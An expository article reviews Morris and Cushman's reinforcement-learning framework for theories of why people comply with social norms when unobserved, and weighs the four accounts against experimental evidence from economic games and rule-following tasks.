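# Morris and Cushman's common framework for theories of norm compliance

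## Why people follow norms unobserved, and the decision model used to explain it

A social norm is a behavioural rule that members of a group know and enforce informally, through approval, gossip, snubs or harsher penalties. Norms govern tipping, queueing, dress, returning favours and dividing money among strangers. Social scientists and philosophers have many theories of why people comply with norms. Compliance means doing what a norm prescribes, or avoiding what it forbids, whatever the motive. *A Common Framework for Theories of Norm Compliance* (Morris and Cushman, 2018) restates the most influential of these theories in terms of reinforcement learning, the study of how an agent learns from reward and punishment which actions to take.

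Their puzzle is that people go on complying when nobody can punish them. Travellers tip in restaurants they will never revisit. In laboratories, people split money fairly with strangers whom they will never meet. Morris and Cushman call this the persistence problem, because the compliance persists where the sanctions that might explain it have run out. (They also separate shallow persistence, which experience eventually corrects, from deep persistence, which survives such experience.)

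### The evidence for unobserved compliance

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from one-shot anonymous games. Two people play once, usually for real money, without learning who the other is, so neither can build a reputation or take revenge later. In the dictator game, one player decides how much of a sum to give the other, who has no say. In the ultimatum game, the second player can refuse the offer, and then both get nothing. A player who cared only about money would give nothing as dictator and, as ultimatum proposer, would offer the smallest sum the other would accept. On average, people give more than this in both games. Larney, Rotella and Barclay (2019), in *Stake size effects in Ultimatum Game and Dictator Game offers*, cite an earlier meta-analysis in which dictators gave away about 28% of the stake on average and 36% gave nothing. Ultimatum offers in industrialised societies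 average 40–50% of the stake.

Giving in the dictator game is clearer evidence that people follow norms without a selfish reason than fair offers in the ultimatum game, where proposers have a selfish reason to be fair because responders tend to refuse offers below 20–30% of the stake. The puzzling behaviour in the ultimatum game is the refusal, because the responder gives up money to punish a stranger who will have no chance to behave better next time.

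According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), people often conform to norms when they run almost no risk of detection, so fear of sanctions cannot explain their behaviour. This is awkward for the simplest theory of norms, that people obey because they would be worse off if they disobeyed. The usual reply is that they have internalized the norm and would feel guilt or shame at breaking it. If that were generally true, norms should change slowly and people's beliefs about right conduct should match what they do. But norms sometimes collapse quickly, and beliefs about honesty, which most people acquire in childhood, often don't correlate with honest behaviour. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri argues instead that people learn a norm in small groups where others do watch and retaliate, then carry it into new encounters as a "default rule" until the disadvantages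 of keeping it become plainly excessive.

More recent experiments remove even the partner. In *Why people follow rules*, Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025) had online participants move a circle across a screen, past a red traffic light, to a finishing line. Each participant started with 20 money units and lost one every second. The instructions stated that the rule was to wait for green and made clear that finishing faster paid more. The decision did not affect anyone else's earnings, and there was no penalty for jumping the light. 70% of participants waited, as did 58% of those who first had to answer questions about how the payments worked. On average, participants gave up 48% of their possible earnings by waiting.

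In later versions, Gächter and colleagues added motives one at a time. When a charity donation was at stake, so that a violation hurt someone, 61% waited. Adding a 10% chance of losing all one's earnings for a violation barely changed compliance, while a 90% chance raised it to 78%. Strong sanctions therefore matter, but most of the compliance occurred without them. These results call for some caution, because an arbitrary rule that an experimenter has just announced is not yet a social norm, since no group has ever enforced it. Still, participants seem to have treated it as one. About 90% of uninvolved onlookers expected most people to find rule-breaking at least somewhat inappropriate. Many participants waited only if enough others did, or if enough others disapproved of going before the light changed, while about a fifth waited regardless.

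A field experiment by Winking and Mizer suggests that some laboratory behaviour does not carry over to places where people really are unobserved. Robert Kurzban's *Are All Dictator Game Results Artifacts?* describes the set-up, at a bus stop in Las Vegas. One confederate stood nearby, busy on the phone. Another, supposedly late for a ride to the airport, offered a lone stranger $20 in casino chips. The stranger could share the chips with the person on the phone and did not know that this was an experiment. According to the abstract that Decision Science News reprinted, no participant shared anything. Dictators in laboratories may give because they know that a researcher will look at the results. Or people at bus stops may recognise no norm about sharing chips, since Morris and Cushman remark in a footnote that the norms of the dictator game are notoriously fickle. In either case, the 28%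 that dictators give in the laboratory is poor evidence of how much people share when they believe they are alone.

Some people may also comply by mistake. In a public goods game, each member of a group can pay into a common pot, which the experimenter enlarges and divides equally, so every contribution helps the group but costs the contributor money. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, set out the "confused learners" hypothesis, which holds that players contribute early because they misunderstand the game, then stop as they learn how to earn more. How many players are confused remains in dispute. Wang and colleagues put the share at 2.5–4%, but Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024), in *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, reply that in one of Wang's own studies 74%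 of players got a comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. Confusion is a much less plausible explanation of tipping or dictator giving, where there is little to misunderstand. In the traffic-light task, checking that people understood the payments reduced compliance by 12 percentage points but did not eliminate most of it, which gives a rough idea of how much confusion contributed there.

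### Why the theories needed a shared language

By 2018, psychologists and economists had many answers to the persistence problem but lacked a way to compare them. Some theorists explained fair splits by imitation, others by heuristics (quick rules of thumb that usually work well), and others by social preferences (a taste for fairness or for other people's welfare). But imitation is a way people acquire behaviour, a heuristic is a way they choose, and a preference is what their choices aim to satisfy. A person could acquire a preference for fairness by imitating others and then act on it by rule of thumb, so evidence for one explanation need not count against the others.

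Morris and Cushman, both in Harvard's psychology department, proposed a common vocabulary for theories of norm compliance in *Social Philosophy and Policy* in December 2018. They aimed to "identify the precise cognitive variables that norms might alter". They treat each theory as a claim about which part of a decision process a norm changes: the expected consequences, the stored value of an action, the things a person finds rewarding, or the options that come to mind. Theories have remained varied since then, and Westra and Andrews, in *A pluralistic framework for the psychology of norms*, list prediction-error minimization, reinforcement learning, shared intentionality and specially evolved mechanisms among the constructs in current use.

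Cushman had taken the same approach to moral judgment in 2013. At the time, psychologists commonly explained people's verdicts on moral dilemmas as a contest between emotion and reason. Cushman objected that each side of the contest requires both. Reasoning that five deaths are worse than one motivates only people who care about the deaths, and a gut reaction against pushing a man off a bridge depends on a fairly detailed understanding of what pushing involves. He proposed distinguishing instead between the values people attach to actions (lying is bad) and those they attach to outcomes (this lie will hurt George). He took that distinction from two families of learning algorithms, and the 2018 paper extends the approach from moral judgment to norms.

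### The decision model

The framework is built on the Markov decision process (MDP), which describes a choice problem by its states, actions, transitions and rewards. Morris and Cushman illustrate it with a rat in a maze, where finding cheese is worth +1 and getting a shock is worth −1. The table compares the rat with a traveller who is about to pay a restaurant bill.

| Variable | What it represents | The rat | The traveller |
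| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State space, S | The situations that the agent distinguishes | Positions in the maze | "Paying the bill", "back on the street" |
| Action set, A | The options that the agent considers in a state | Turn left, turn right | Tip, leave without tipping |
| Transition function, T(s, a, s′) | The agent's belief about how likely action a in state s is to lead to state s′ | "Left probably leads to the cheese" | "If I leave nothing, the waiter may make a scene" |
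| Reward function, R(s, a, s′) | How good or bad the agent finds that step in itself | Cheese +1, shock −1 | The money, the embarrassment of a scene |
| Cached value, Q(s, a) | A stored average of the reward that action a has brought in state s | "Left here has been good" | "Tipping has gone well" |

A policy is a rule that specifies which action to take in each state. The agent must find a policy that brings as much reward as possible over the long run, not just at the next step.

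Everything in the table describes the agent's own mind. T contains the agent's beliefs about consequences, which can be false; a traveller who wrongly expects a waiter to be furious will act on that expectation. R contains the agent's likes and dislikes. A leaves out any action that never occurs to the agent, however easy it would be to do. S depends on how finely the agent distinguishes situations, so someone who doesn't distinguish the local café from a restaurant abroad will treat both as a single state. Because the reward R(s, a, s′) depends partly on the action, an agent can also dislike an action as such.

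Morris and Cushman mention two technical details in a footnote. First, T and R must depend only on the current state, not on the path that led to it. This is the Markov property, which modellers usually satisfy by including any relevant history in the description of the state. Second, a full model has a discount parameter, which makes distant rewards count for less than near ones.

### Planning and habit

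An agent can use this apparatus in two ways. The first is planning, or model-based choice. The agent runs through the possible results of each action, weighs how good each result would be by how likely it is, and adds up. For a single step:

value of a in s = Σ T(s, a, s′) × R(s, a, s′), summing over every s′ that might follow

Suppose the rat believes that the left arm leads to cheese with probability 0.9 and to a shock with probability 0.1. Left is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. If the right arm leads to cheese with probability 0.2 and to a shock otherwise, it is worth −0.6, so the rat goes left. In a longer maze, the rat must repeat this calculation for every position it might reach, and every position after that. Planning therefore takes a lot of computation, and the amount grows quickly with the number of states and actions. But planning is also flexible, because the rat can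 recalculate the value of each arm when a belief in T changes. If it sees somebody swap the cheese and the shock, it can change course at once.

Habit, or model-free choice, skips the calculation. The agent looks up Q for each available action and takes the action with the highest value, without needing to know what it leads to. The agent learns Q from experience, moving the stored value part of the way towards each reward it receives. If the rat moves it a fifth of the way each time, starting from zero, Q for turning left is 0.2 after one piece of cheese, 0.36 after two and 0.49 after three, and gradually approaches 1. When rewards are several steps away, the agent treats reaching a promising position as a small reward, so the last turn before the cheese acquires value first, then the turn before that.

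The weakness of habit is that it adjusts slowly when the world changes. Suppose Q for turning left has reached 0.8 and the experimenter now puts the shock in the left arm. With the same learning rate, Q drops to 0.44 after the first shock and 0.15 after the second, and it falls below zero only after the third.

A well-known experiment with rats separates the two kinds of choice. The experimenter trains a hungry rat to press a lever for food, lets it eat until it is full, and then puts it back in front of the lever. A rat that plans should stop pressing, because it knows the lever brings food, which it no longer wants. After moderate training, rats behave more like this, but after very long training, the full rat keeps pressing. Its Q for the lever is still high because it is based on presses made when the rat was hungry, and a single meal away from the lever doesn't change it.

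Morris and Cushman borrowed this framework partly because its distinction between planning and habit has support from outside the study of norms. Model-free methods emerged in computer science in the 1980s and soon enabled programs to play backgammon at a human level. Neuroscientists then found signs of the same calculations in the brain's dopamine circuits.

### The case for treating compliance as value-guided

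All of this helps only if people weigh value at all when they follow norms, rather than obeying by reflex. Morris and Cushman give two reasons to think they do. The first is that people comply less when compliance requires more sacrifice, much as they buy less of a good when its price rises.

One study they cite only partly supports this. In *Heuristics guide the implementation of social preferences in one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma experiments*, Capraro, Jordan and Rand (2014) varied the ratio of a contribution's benefit to its cost. As the ratio rose, fewer people gave nothing and more gave everything, but a substantial group gave exactly half at every ratio.

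Later results are weaker still. Larney and colleagues pooled 31 studies with 3,233 participants and found that larger stakes reduced the share that dictators gave by 0.14 standard deviations, a small effect, and left ultimatum offers almost unchanged. Stake size is an imperfect measure of price, though. Giving half of $1,000 costs more than giving half of $10, but it also leaves the giver with more, and an ultimatum proposer with a large stake has more to lose from a refusal. *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* (2024) comes closer to a direct test. The experimenters doubled the amount each group member received per unit contributed, from 0.4 to 0.8, which cut the contributor's net cost from 0.6 to 0.2. Average contributions changed by less than one percentage point (95% confidence interval about −6 to +5).

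In some settings, then, people comply less when compliance requires a greater sacrifice, but in others the effect is barely visible. This is only a limited problem for the framework, because an agent who relies on Q will also be slow to notice a change in the sacrifice required. It still weakens the argument. If sensitivity to the sacrifice is evidence of value-guided choice, and insensitivity is compatible with it, then experiments that vary only the sacrifice cannot show whether compliance is value-guided.

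The second reason comes from brain imaging. Regions that respond to value in general, including the value of money, are also active when people cooperate, share fairly or punish cheats. Morris and Cushman cite, among others, a 2011 study by Zaki and Mitchell that linked equitable decisions to neural markers of intrinsic value. These findings fit the idea that people weigh fairness and money on a single scale. They are only suggestive, because such a region might register that a fair outcome is pleasant without having caused the choice.

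Morris and Cushman admit that not all behaviour is value-guided. They also cite psychologists who doubt that the brain calculates value at all, or who hold that people construct their preferences only when asked about them. If those psychologists are right about norms, there may be no stable R for a norm to change.

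## Four explanations of compliance, each tied to one part of the decision model

Morris and Cushman group theories of compliance by the variable that a norm changes. On the planning account, norms change T: people comply because they expect bad consequences if they don't. On the habit account, norms change Q, because past approval and punishment have given complying a higher stored value than violating. On the internalization account, norms change R, so that people find complying good in itself. On the choice-set account, norms change A by keeping violations out of the options people consider. More than one account can be true of the same person. A traveller might tip partly from habit and partly because he likes being generous. But the accounts lead to different predictions about what he will do once he is sure nobody is watching.

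An invented example helps show how the four explanations differ. An agent can keep 10 units of money or split them 5–5 with a stranger. When other people are watching, splitting also earns the agent a good reputation worth another 6. Splitting is then worth 11 and keeping is worth 10, so the agent splits. Later, the choice becomes anonymous, and splitting no longer earns the extra 6.

### Planning: norms change expected consequences

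In Plato's *Republic*, Glaucon tells the story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible, then uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. Glaucon, who wants Socrates to refute him, argues that a just man with such a ring would behave no better than an unjust one. In the decision model, the ring changes T but not R, because the shepherd wants the same things as before but taking them no longer leads to punishment. Morris and Cushman call the view that people comply to avoid punishment the folk theory of compliance.

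In *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, the philosopher Daniel Kelly describes a modern counterpart who loves driving fast but stays under 55 mph to avoid a ticket. She speeds up as soon as the limit rises to 80 or she reaches a stretch of road she knows has no police.

This account is attractive because it needs no special moral motive, only desires that everyone agrees people have. It also explains why compliance in the traffic-light task rose when violators faced a 90% chance of losing their earnings. But it has trouble explaining why compliance persists when choices are anonymous. In the invented example, the planner compares 5 with 10 as soon as it learns that the choice is anonymous, and keeps the money in the first round.

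A defender can reply that people are seldom sure they are anonymous. In a 2011 paper that Morris and Cushman cite, Delton and colleagues similarly argue that people can rarely be certain they will never meet a stranger again, and that they can lose a lot by mistaking a lasting relationship for a single encounter. If the agent puts the chance that its choice will affect its reputation at q, splitting is worth 5 + 6q, which beats 10 only if q is above 5/6. If the reputation were worth 60 instead of 6, any chance above 1/12 would be enough. Doubt can therefore sustain compliance where a reputation is worth far more than the money at stake. This is plausible in a village, but much less so in a brief online task among strangers.

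### Habit: norms change cached values

The psychologist David Rand and his colleagues defend a version of the habit account called the social heuristics hypothesis. According to the summary in *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015), deliberation takes effort, and cooperating usually benefits people in daily life because they meet again. People therefore adopt a rule such as "always cooperate", or "always cooperate outside business", and still follow it in the laboratory, where it no longer benefits them. This explains anonymous generosity without assuming that anyone has unselfish motives.

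In the example, the habitual agent begins with Q(split) = 11 and Q(keep) = 10, the values it learned while others were watching. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q(split) then falls:

- after one anonymous split: 11 + 0.1 × (5 − 11) = 10.4
- after two: 10.4 + 0.1 × (5 − 10.4) = 9.86

Since 9.86 is below 10, the agent switches to keeping after two anonymous rounds. This is shallow persistence, and how long it lasts depends on the agent's history. If people had punished the agent for keeping, so that Q(keep) was 7, it would go on splitting for 11 rounds. A single-round experiment ends before the agent can unlearn anything.

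Outside the laboratory, the habit might never wear off, even after many anonymous encounters, if enough observed ones come in between. If a fraction f of the agent's encounters are anonymous and it doesn't distinguish them from the others, splitting brings 11 − 6f on average. That is above 10 as long as fewer than one encounter in six is anonymous, though a run of bad luck could still push Q below 10 for a while.

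The habit account has a gap, though. *Rethinking spontaneous giving* points out that people can apply an everyday heuristic to a new setting only if they first recognise that the setting is similar to everyday ones, which may itself take some effort. In the decision model, if the agent does not treat the laboratory as the same state as ordinary life, Q has no stored value for the laboratory, and the habit account makes no prediction until the agent has learned a value there.

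### Internalization: norms change what people find rewarding

An internalizer doesn't need an audience to comply. In the example, it gets 6 from fairness itself, so an anonymous split is worth 5 + 6 = 11, against 10 for keeping the money. It shows deep persistence, continuing to split however many anonymous rounds it plays, because each round brings exactly the reward it expects. But a large enough pot outweighs the reward from fairness. With a pot of 20, splitting is worth 10 + 6 = 16 and keeping is worth 20, so the agent keeps the money. It splits any pot below 12 and keeps any pot above that.

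Economists have developed this account furthest. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation*, set out to explain why people share fairly in some experiments and behave selfishly in others, particularly in competitive markets. They assume that some people dislike unequal outcomes. For two players, with x₁ as a person's own money and x₂ as the other's, the person's utility is

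U = x₁ − α × max(x₂ − x₁, 0) − β × max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

Here α measures how much the person dislikes having less than the other, and β how much the person dislikes having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is no larger than α and lies between 0 and 1. The theory is appealing because fixed preferences can produce both fair and selfish behaviour. In some competitive games, a single selfish player can lead even very fair-minded players to act selfishly, because sacrificing money would not make the result more equal.

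Unlike the invented internalizer, a Fehr–Schmidt dictator makes the same choice whatever the size of the pot. Keeping a pot of 10 gives a utility of 10 − 10β and splitting it gives 5, so the dictator splits if β is above 0.5. Doubling the pot doubles both utilities, so a dictator who splits 10 will also split 20, or 20,000. The model also implies that dictators give either half or nothing. Fehr and Schmidt admit that the data refute this, since about 60% gave something in between in one experiment they cite. To allow for intermediate gifts, they suggest letting the dislike of being ahead grow more than proportionally with the gap.

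The invented agent's flat 6 is closer to the loss in López-Pérez's *Aversion to norm-breaking* (2008). In that model, "principled" players who break a norm they have internalized lose a fixed amount for each other player who has respected it, no matter how far they deviate. López-Pérez presents this as a deliberate simplification, and he means the model to cover dress codes, etiquette and honesty as well as fairness.

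These theories define R(s, a, s′) differently. Fehr and Schmidt attach value to the outcome, s′. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure Altruism and Donations to Public Goods*, attaches some of it to the act, a, since donors may enjoy a "warm glow" from giving. The difference matters when a government taxes donors and passes the money to the charity they support. Donors who cared only about the charity's total income would cut their gifts by the full amount of the tax. Andreoni showed that donors who also value the act of giving would cut their gifts by less than the tax.

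A person might instead value an act only because a particular norm requires it, or might value following norms whatever they require. In both cases R depends on s and a together, because what a norm requires varies with the situation. The table shows how people with these different values would respond in three cases.

| What the person finds rewarding | A computer splits the money equally | No norm calls for sharing | The group adopts a new, arbitrary rule |
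| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal shares (outcome) | Satisfied | Still shares | Unmoved |
| Giving (act) | Gets no glow | Still shares | Unmoved |
| Keeping the fairness norm | Gets no credit | Keeps the money | Unmoved |
| Following norms as such | Gets no credit | Keeps the money | Complies |

People who waited at an experimenter's red light, even though waiting benefited no one, seem to fit the last row best. Someone who fit the first row would have had no reason to wait.

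Other writers use "internalization" more loosely. Kelly describes internalized norms as ones that motivate people directly, bypassing practical reasoning. This combines a claim about R with a claim about automatic choice. Gross and Vostroknutov (2022), in *Why do people follow social norms?*, write that socialization can give people heuristics that result in intrinsic preferences for fairness or honesty. Morris and Cushman's framework separates preferences in R from heuristics stored in Q. The distinction matters because an agent with a heuristic in Q will drop it once following it is no longer rewarded, whereas an agent with a preference in R can weigh the consequences of each option and still split the money.

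### Choice sets: norms remove violations from consideration

No agent can evaluate everything it could do. A diner waiting for the bill could climb on the table or take a stranger's dessert, but considers neither. Something must limit the options before planning or habit can begin, and on the choice-set account, norms help do this by making some actions unthinkable. If the agent in the example has only "split" in A, it splits the pot whether it contains 10, 20 or a million, because it has no other action to compare. If it also considers keeping a pot of 10, and has no other reason to be fair, it compares 5 with 10 and keeps the money.

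Morris and Cushman begin their argument for this account with taboo trade-offs, in which someone exchanges a thing that people hold sacred, such as a child, a friendship or a vote, for something ordinary, such as money. Many people refuse at any price and take offence at the question. If norms acted only on R, some sum should be large enough to outweigh the violation. A defender of internalization could say that the penalty is infinite, but Morris and Cushman answer that an infinite penalty is not really a reward value. A reward function puts everything an agent cares about on one scale so that the agent can trade one thing against another, and an infinite penalty rules out such trades.

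This is mostly right mathematically. Suppose a parent assigns minus infinity to losing a child. Every car journey with the child carries some small chance of this, so every journey has an expected value of minus infinity. The parent then can't prefer a safe road to a dangerous one, although real parents make such comparisons all the time.

The argument gives weaker support to the choice-set account. The parent could attach the infinite penalty to the act of selling the child and a finite one to the risk of an accident. Car journeys would then cause no difficulty, and the parent's choices would be the same as if selling were missing from A. A strict ranking that puts avoiding betrayal ahead of money would also explain the refusals, as would a finite penalty larger than any offer the person is ever likely to get. Refusals alone show that some norms don't behave like a modest entry in R, but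 not which of these explanations is correct.

A person may not consider an option because it never comes to mind, or because they dismiss it as irrelevant without working out what it would bring. Mentioning the option would be enough to put it into A in the first case, but would change nothing in the second. Somebody who reacts with outrage to an offer to buy their child has plainly understood the offer, so taboo trade-offs are evidence of dismissal. In dictator games, the instructions tell players that they may keep everything, so if choice sets explain giving there, players must be dismissing an option they have just read about.

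### Why it can pay not to look

Hoffman and colleagues offer a strategic reason why someone would learn to ignore a profitable option: people trust those who help without first asking what they would have to give up. For example, a colleague who agrees at once to proofread a paper makes a better impression than one who asks how many pages it has.

They model this as the envelope game. In each round, player 1 receives a sealed envelope that shows how large the temptation to defect is, which is usually low and occasionally high. Player 1 chooses whether to look inside, then cooperates or defects. Player 2 sees both choices and decides whether to continue the relationship. If player 2 continues, another round follows with probability w. Cooperation earns player 1 a payoff of a per round, so lasting cooperation is worth a/(1 − w). Defection earns c_l when the temptation is low, which happens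 with probability p, and c_h when it is high.

If player 2 leaves only after a defection, player 1 can look freely and will defect when the temptation is high, unless a/(1 − w) is at least c_h. If player 2 leaves as soon as player 1 looks, player 1 can respond only to the average temptation. Cooperating without looking is then stable under a weaker condition:

a/(1 − w) ≥ p × c_l + (1 − p) × c_h

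As a made-up example, let a = 1 and w = 0.9, which makes the relationship worth 10. Suppose the temptation is 2 with probability 0.9 and 30 with probability 0.1. A player who looks will eventually see a temptation of 30 and defect. A player who doesn't look faces an average temptation of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8, which is less than 10, and so does better to cooperate. Player 2 has reason to insist that the other player not look if the rare defections do enough harm to make a partner who cooperates only when the temptation is low worse than no partner.

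People need not reason their way to this strategy. Hoffman and colleagues simulated populations in which successful strategies spread, and cooperating without looking also emerged. They suggest that taboos work in this way, because a person who even calculates the price of a child shows that other sacred things may not be safe with them. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) extends the idea to players who meet only once.

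The argument works only if other people can detect looking, for instance from a pause or a question. It also fits the choice-set account only in part, because Player 1 in the envelope game can always defect and gives up only information about the payoff from defecting. That is much more like dismissing an option without weighing it than like failing to think of it. Some givers may even want the selfish option in view. In Evren and Minardi's (2011) theory of warm glow, people value being free to act selfishly even when they plan not to, and an agent whose A contained only "split" would not have that freedom.

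### How easily each kind of compliance comes undone

Morris and Cushman predict that the accounts also differ in what it takes to stop people complying. If compliance depends on T, people should stop as soon as they are convincingly told that nobody will punish them. If it depends on Q, they need to experience that compliance no longer pays. If it depends on R, neither instruction nor experience should have much effect, because learning what an action leads to doesn't change what people like. On the choice-set account, a passing remark could undo compliance if the option of violating the norm had never come to mind, but could have no effect if people dismiss that option.

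The prediction about R needs a qualification. Gross and Vostroknutov stress that many people comply only if others do, and in López-Pérez's model this can happen while R stays fixed. Suppose a principled person gains 5 by breaking a norm but loses 2 for each other player who respects it. The person complies when four others do, because breaking the norm would mean losing 8, but not when only one does, because the loss would be only 2. So a norm that everyone has internalized could still collapse within days if enough people saw others break it, and a rapid collapse doesn't prove that compliance depended on T or Q.

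### The state space

A norm could also change S, the situations that a person distinguishes, though none of the theories that Morris and Cushman review uses this variable. Their example is impartiality, understood as not registering who someone is. An examiner who has to mark her nephew's essay might mark it fairly because she fears discovery (T) or because she would hate to be unfair (R). In both cases she knows whose essay it is and resists favouring him. If the norm acts on S, "my nephew's essay" and "a stranger's essay" are the same state for her, "an essay". Expectations, rewards, stored values and options all attach to states, so she cannot treat the two differently and has no temptation to resist. Anonymous marking has the same effect by hiding the student's name. It is less certain that people can do this to themselves, since it is hard not to notice that a student is a relative.

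A norm acting on S could also explain persistence. Hoffman and colleagues describe a variant of their game in which player 1 can look to learn how likely the relationship is to continue. They suggest that people may have learned not to consider who is watching. In the invented example, such an agent would see only "dividing money", with or without an audience. Even a pure planner would then value splitting at 11 − 6f, and would keep splitting in private as long as fewer than one occasion in six was private.

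## Where the explanations disagree and what experiments show

### Time pressure and habit

An agent that looks up a stored value can choose faster than one that plans. If people comply out of habit, they should comply more when hurried, and less when they have time to notice that compliance brings them nothing. Morris and Cushman relied for evidence on *Cooperation, Fast and Slow* (2016), in which David Rand pooled 67 studies with 17,647 participants. The experimenters pushed people towards intuition or deliberation, for instance with a time limit, before an economic game. In games where selfishness was certain to earn a player more, people pushed towards intuition cooperated more, by about 6 percentage points.

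A replication attempt the next year did not support the idea. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) describes how 21 laboratories repeated an experiment that Rand and two colleagues published in 2012. Students played a public goods game in groups of four, with $4 each or a similar sum in local money, and got back half of what they contributed. Some of the 3,596 participants had to decide within 10 seconds, and the others had to wait at least that long. The hurried participants gave 0.37 percentage points less than the others (95% confidence interval −2.60 to 1.86).

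The 2012 experimenters had found a gap of 15 points in the other direction, but only after leaving out everyone who missed the time limit. When Bouwmeester and colleagues did the same, they also found a gap, of 10.37 points. Leaving these people out can create a gap even if hurrying has no effect. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 70% of their money, while the other half decide slowly and give 50%, whatever the instructions. The hurried group and the group told to wait would then both give 60% on average. Dropping the slow people from the hurried group raises its average to 70%, but the other group's average hardly changes, because almost anyone can wait. In the 21 laboratories, 65.9% of the hurried participants missed the limit, while only 7.5% of the others answered too soon.

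Keeping everyone in the analysis also has a drawback, because an instruction that most people fail to follow may be a weak test of intuition. But the instruction did speed people up. In 20 of the 21 laboratories, the hurried group averaged 11 to 16 seconds, compared with 22 to 34 for the other group.

Later experiments have had mixed results. *Is intuition really cooperative?* reports that 12 of the time-limit studies Rand had pooled came from groups unconnected with his, and that none of those 12 found that hurrying people made them more cooperative. It then describes an independent experiment that did. In *Contextualised strong reciprocity explains selfless cooperation despite selfish intuitions*, hurried participants contributed slightly less, 6.20 out of 10 against 6.50. Adding newer experiments to Rand's collection reduces the average effect of intuition on cooperation to about 2 percentage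 points. The effect falls to about 1 point without six experiments that told people to rely on emotion rather than reason, which participants may have understood as a request to be nice.

Cooperation might be a poor test of the habit account, but studies of other norms don't support it much either. Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens (2020), in *Altruism, fast and slow?*, pooled 22 studies of giving, with more than 12,000 participants, and found an effect of intuition very close to zero. Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues (2019), in *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty*, found that encouraging intuition raised the odds of lying by nearly half when the lie hurt nobody in particular, which is the opposite of what the habit account predicts. It made no significant difference when the lie hurt a specific person.

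Even a reliable effect of time pressure on cooperation would not show that a norm was responsible. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that hurrying people increased cooperation when the instructions presented the game as a competition, but not when they used the standard cooperative wording. They took this as a sign that intuition favours cooperation itself rather than compliance with norms. Morris and Cushman acknowledge the general difficulty. The ideal study would vary both the time available and the presence of a norm, but researchers had often not run it. If the norm works through Q, its presence should affect hurried people more than people with time to think. The norm would also have to be familiar, because people have no stored value for a new rule.

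Habit looks more plausible as an explanation of why people follow norms against harm. In *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) pooled studies of cooperation, altruism, honesty, reciprocity and moral judgment, and concluded that intuition favours self-preservation, which includes avoiding harm to others, especially when harming them is risky for oneself.

In 2020, the neuroscientist Patricia Lockwood and her colleagues studied how people learn to avoid choices that could give painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. Experiments of this kind distinguish habit from planning by using two steps, where each first choice usually leads to one situation but rarely to another. If a choice happens to lead to the rarer situation and nobody gets a shock, a habitual learner repeats the choice because it turned out well. A planner switches to the other choice, because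 that one usually leads to the safe situation. Participants relied more on habitual learning when protecting the stranger than when protecting themselves.

This is better evidence of the mechanism than any time limit provides, because it identifies habit by its pattern of learning rather than its speed. But the experimenters did not vary a norm. The participants must also have already disliked hurting a stranger, or a harmless outcome would not have rewarded them. So their choices came from Q, but Q was learned from an R that already included another person's pain.

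### Persistence and uncorrected avoidance

Morris and Cushman distinguish habit from internalization by how long people keep complying once sanctions are gone. Habit should produce only shallow persistence, meaning that people eventually learn from experience to stop complying. If they still comply after many unobserved encounters, their persistence is deep, and the norm has presumably changed the reward function, R.

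This inference can fail because some habits prevent the experience that would correct them. The agent that can keep 10 units or split them 5–5 may have no taste for fairness and still split. People once punished it for keeping, so Q(keep) = 2. Nobody is watching any more, so keeping would now bring 10, but the agent splits because Q(split) = 5. Splitting brings the 5 it expected, so Q(split) stays the same. Q(keep) changes only when the agent keeps, so it never rises above 2 and the agent goes on splitting.

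The outcome depends on how severe the old punishment was. In the earlier example, Q(keep) was 7, so Q(split) eventually sank below it and the agent changed its behaviour. If the stored value for keeping is below 5, the agent never stops splitting. Harsh punishment can therefore produce a habit that looks exactly like internalization, without any unusual assumptions. In the 1950s, the psychologists Richard Solomon and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to jump a barrier to escape a shock. Some went on jumping for hundreds of trials after the shocks had stopped, and jumping kept them from finding out that they had.

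Occasional mistakes would slowly teach the agent to keep the money. With a learning rate of 0.1, Q(keep) rises from 2 to 2.8 the first time the agent keeps the money by accident, and it passes 5 on the fifth accident. An agent that slips once in 20 rounds would need about 100 rounds to make five mistakes, and a person who is careful about norms may slip much less often.

An experimenter could speed this up by making the participant keep the money several times without punishment before offering a free choice. The habitual agent would go on keeping it, while an internalizer would return to splitting it because it still prefers splitting. Watching people comply for longer cannot distinguish the two.

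The largest recent study of unobserved compliance is limited by its small stakes. Gächter and colleagues ran their traffic-light task and its variants with 14,034 participants. In the basic version, most people waited for the green light and gave up about half their possible earnings, but the full 20 units were worth only a dollar.

One group did the task alone three times. Among those who had first answered questions about the payments, 49.8% waited in the first round, 63.2% in the second and 59.0% in the third. Without the questions, the figures were 74.0%, 84.5% and 83.4%. A weak habit might have begun to fade over these rounds, but compliance did not. However, three rounds are few, and participants who waited each time never found out what jumping the light was like. Gächter and colleagues also cite an experiment in which the rule was to put balls into the less profitable of two buckets.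 The same people took part twice, a month apart, and the compliance rate barely changed, from 60.8% to 62.2%. This is evidence of a stable disposition, which could be either a preference or a habit.

A second version of the task had no traffic light, only a grey area where participants were to wait until a cross disappeared. Of the 1,251 people who did it, all after answering the payment questions, 59.7% complied, close to the 58% who had waited at the light after answering them. This rules out learned obedience to red lights as the only reason people waited. They may still have been following a broader habit of doing what instructions call "the rule", which schools and employers have rewarded for years, or responding to the experimenter's authority. Gächter and colleagues reply that all rules demand something, so the demand is part of what they wanted to study. That is fair for rules in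 general, but a social norm usually has no single author whom people might want to please.

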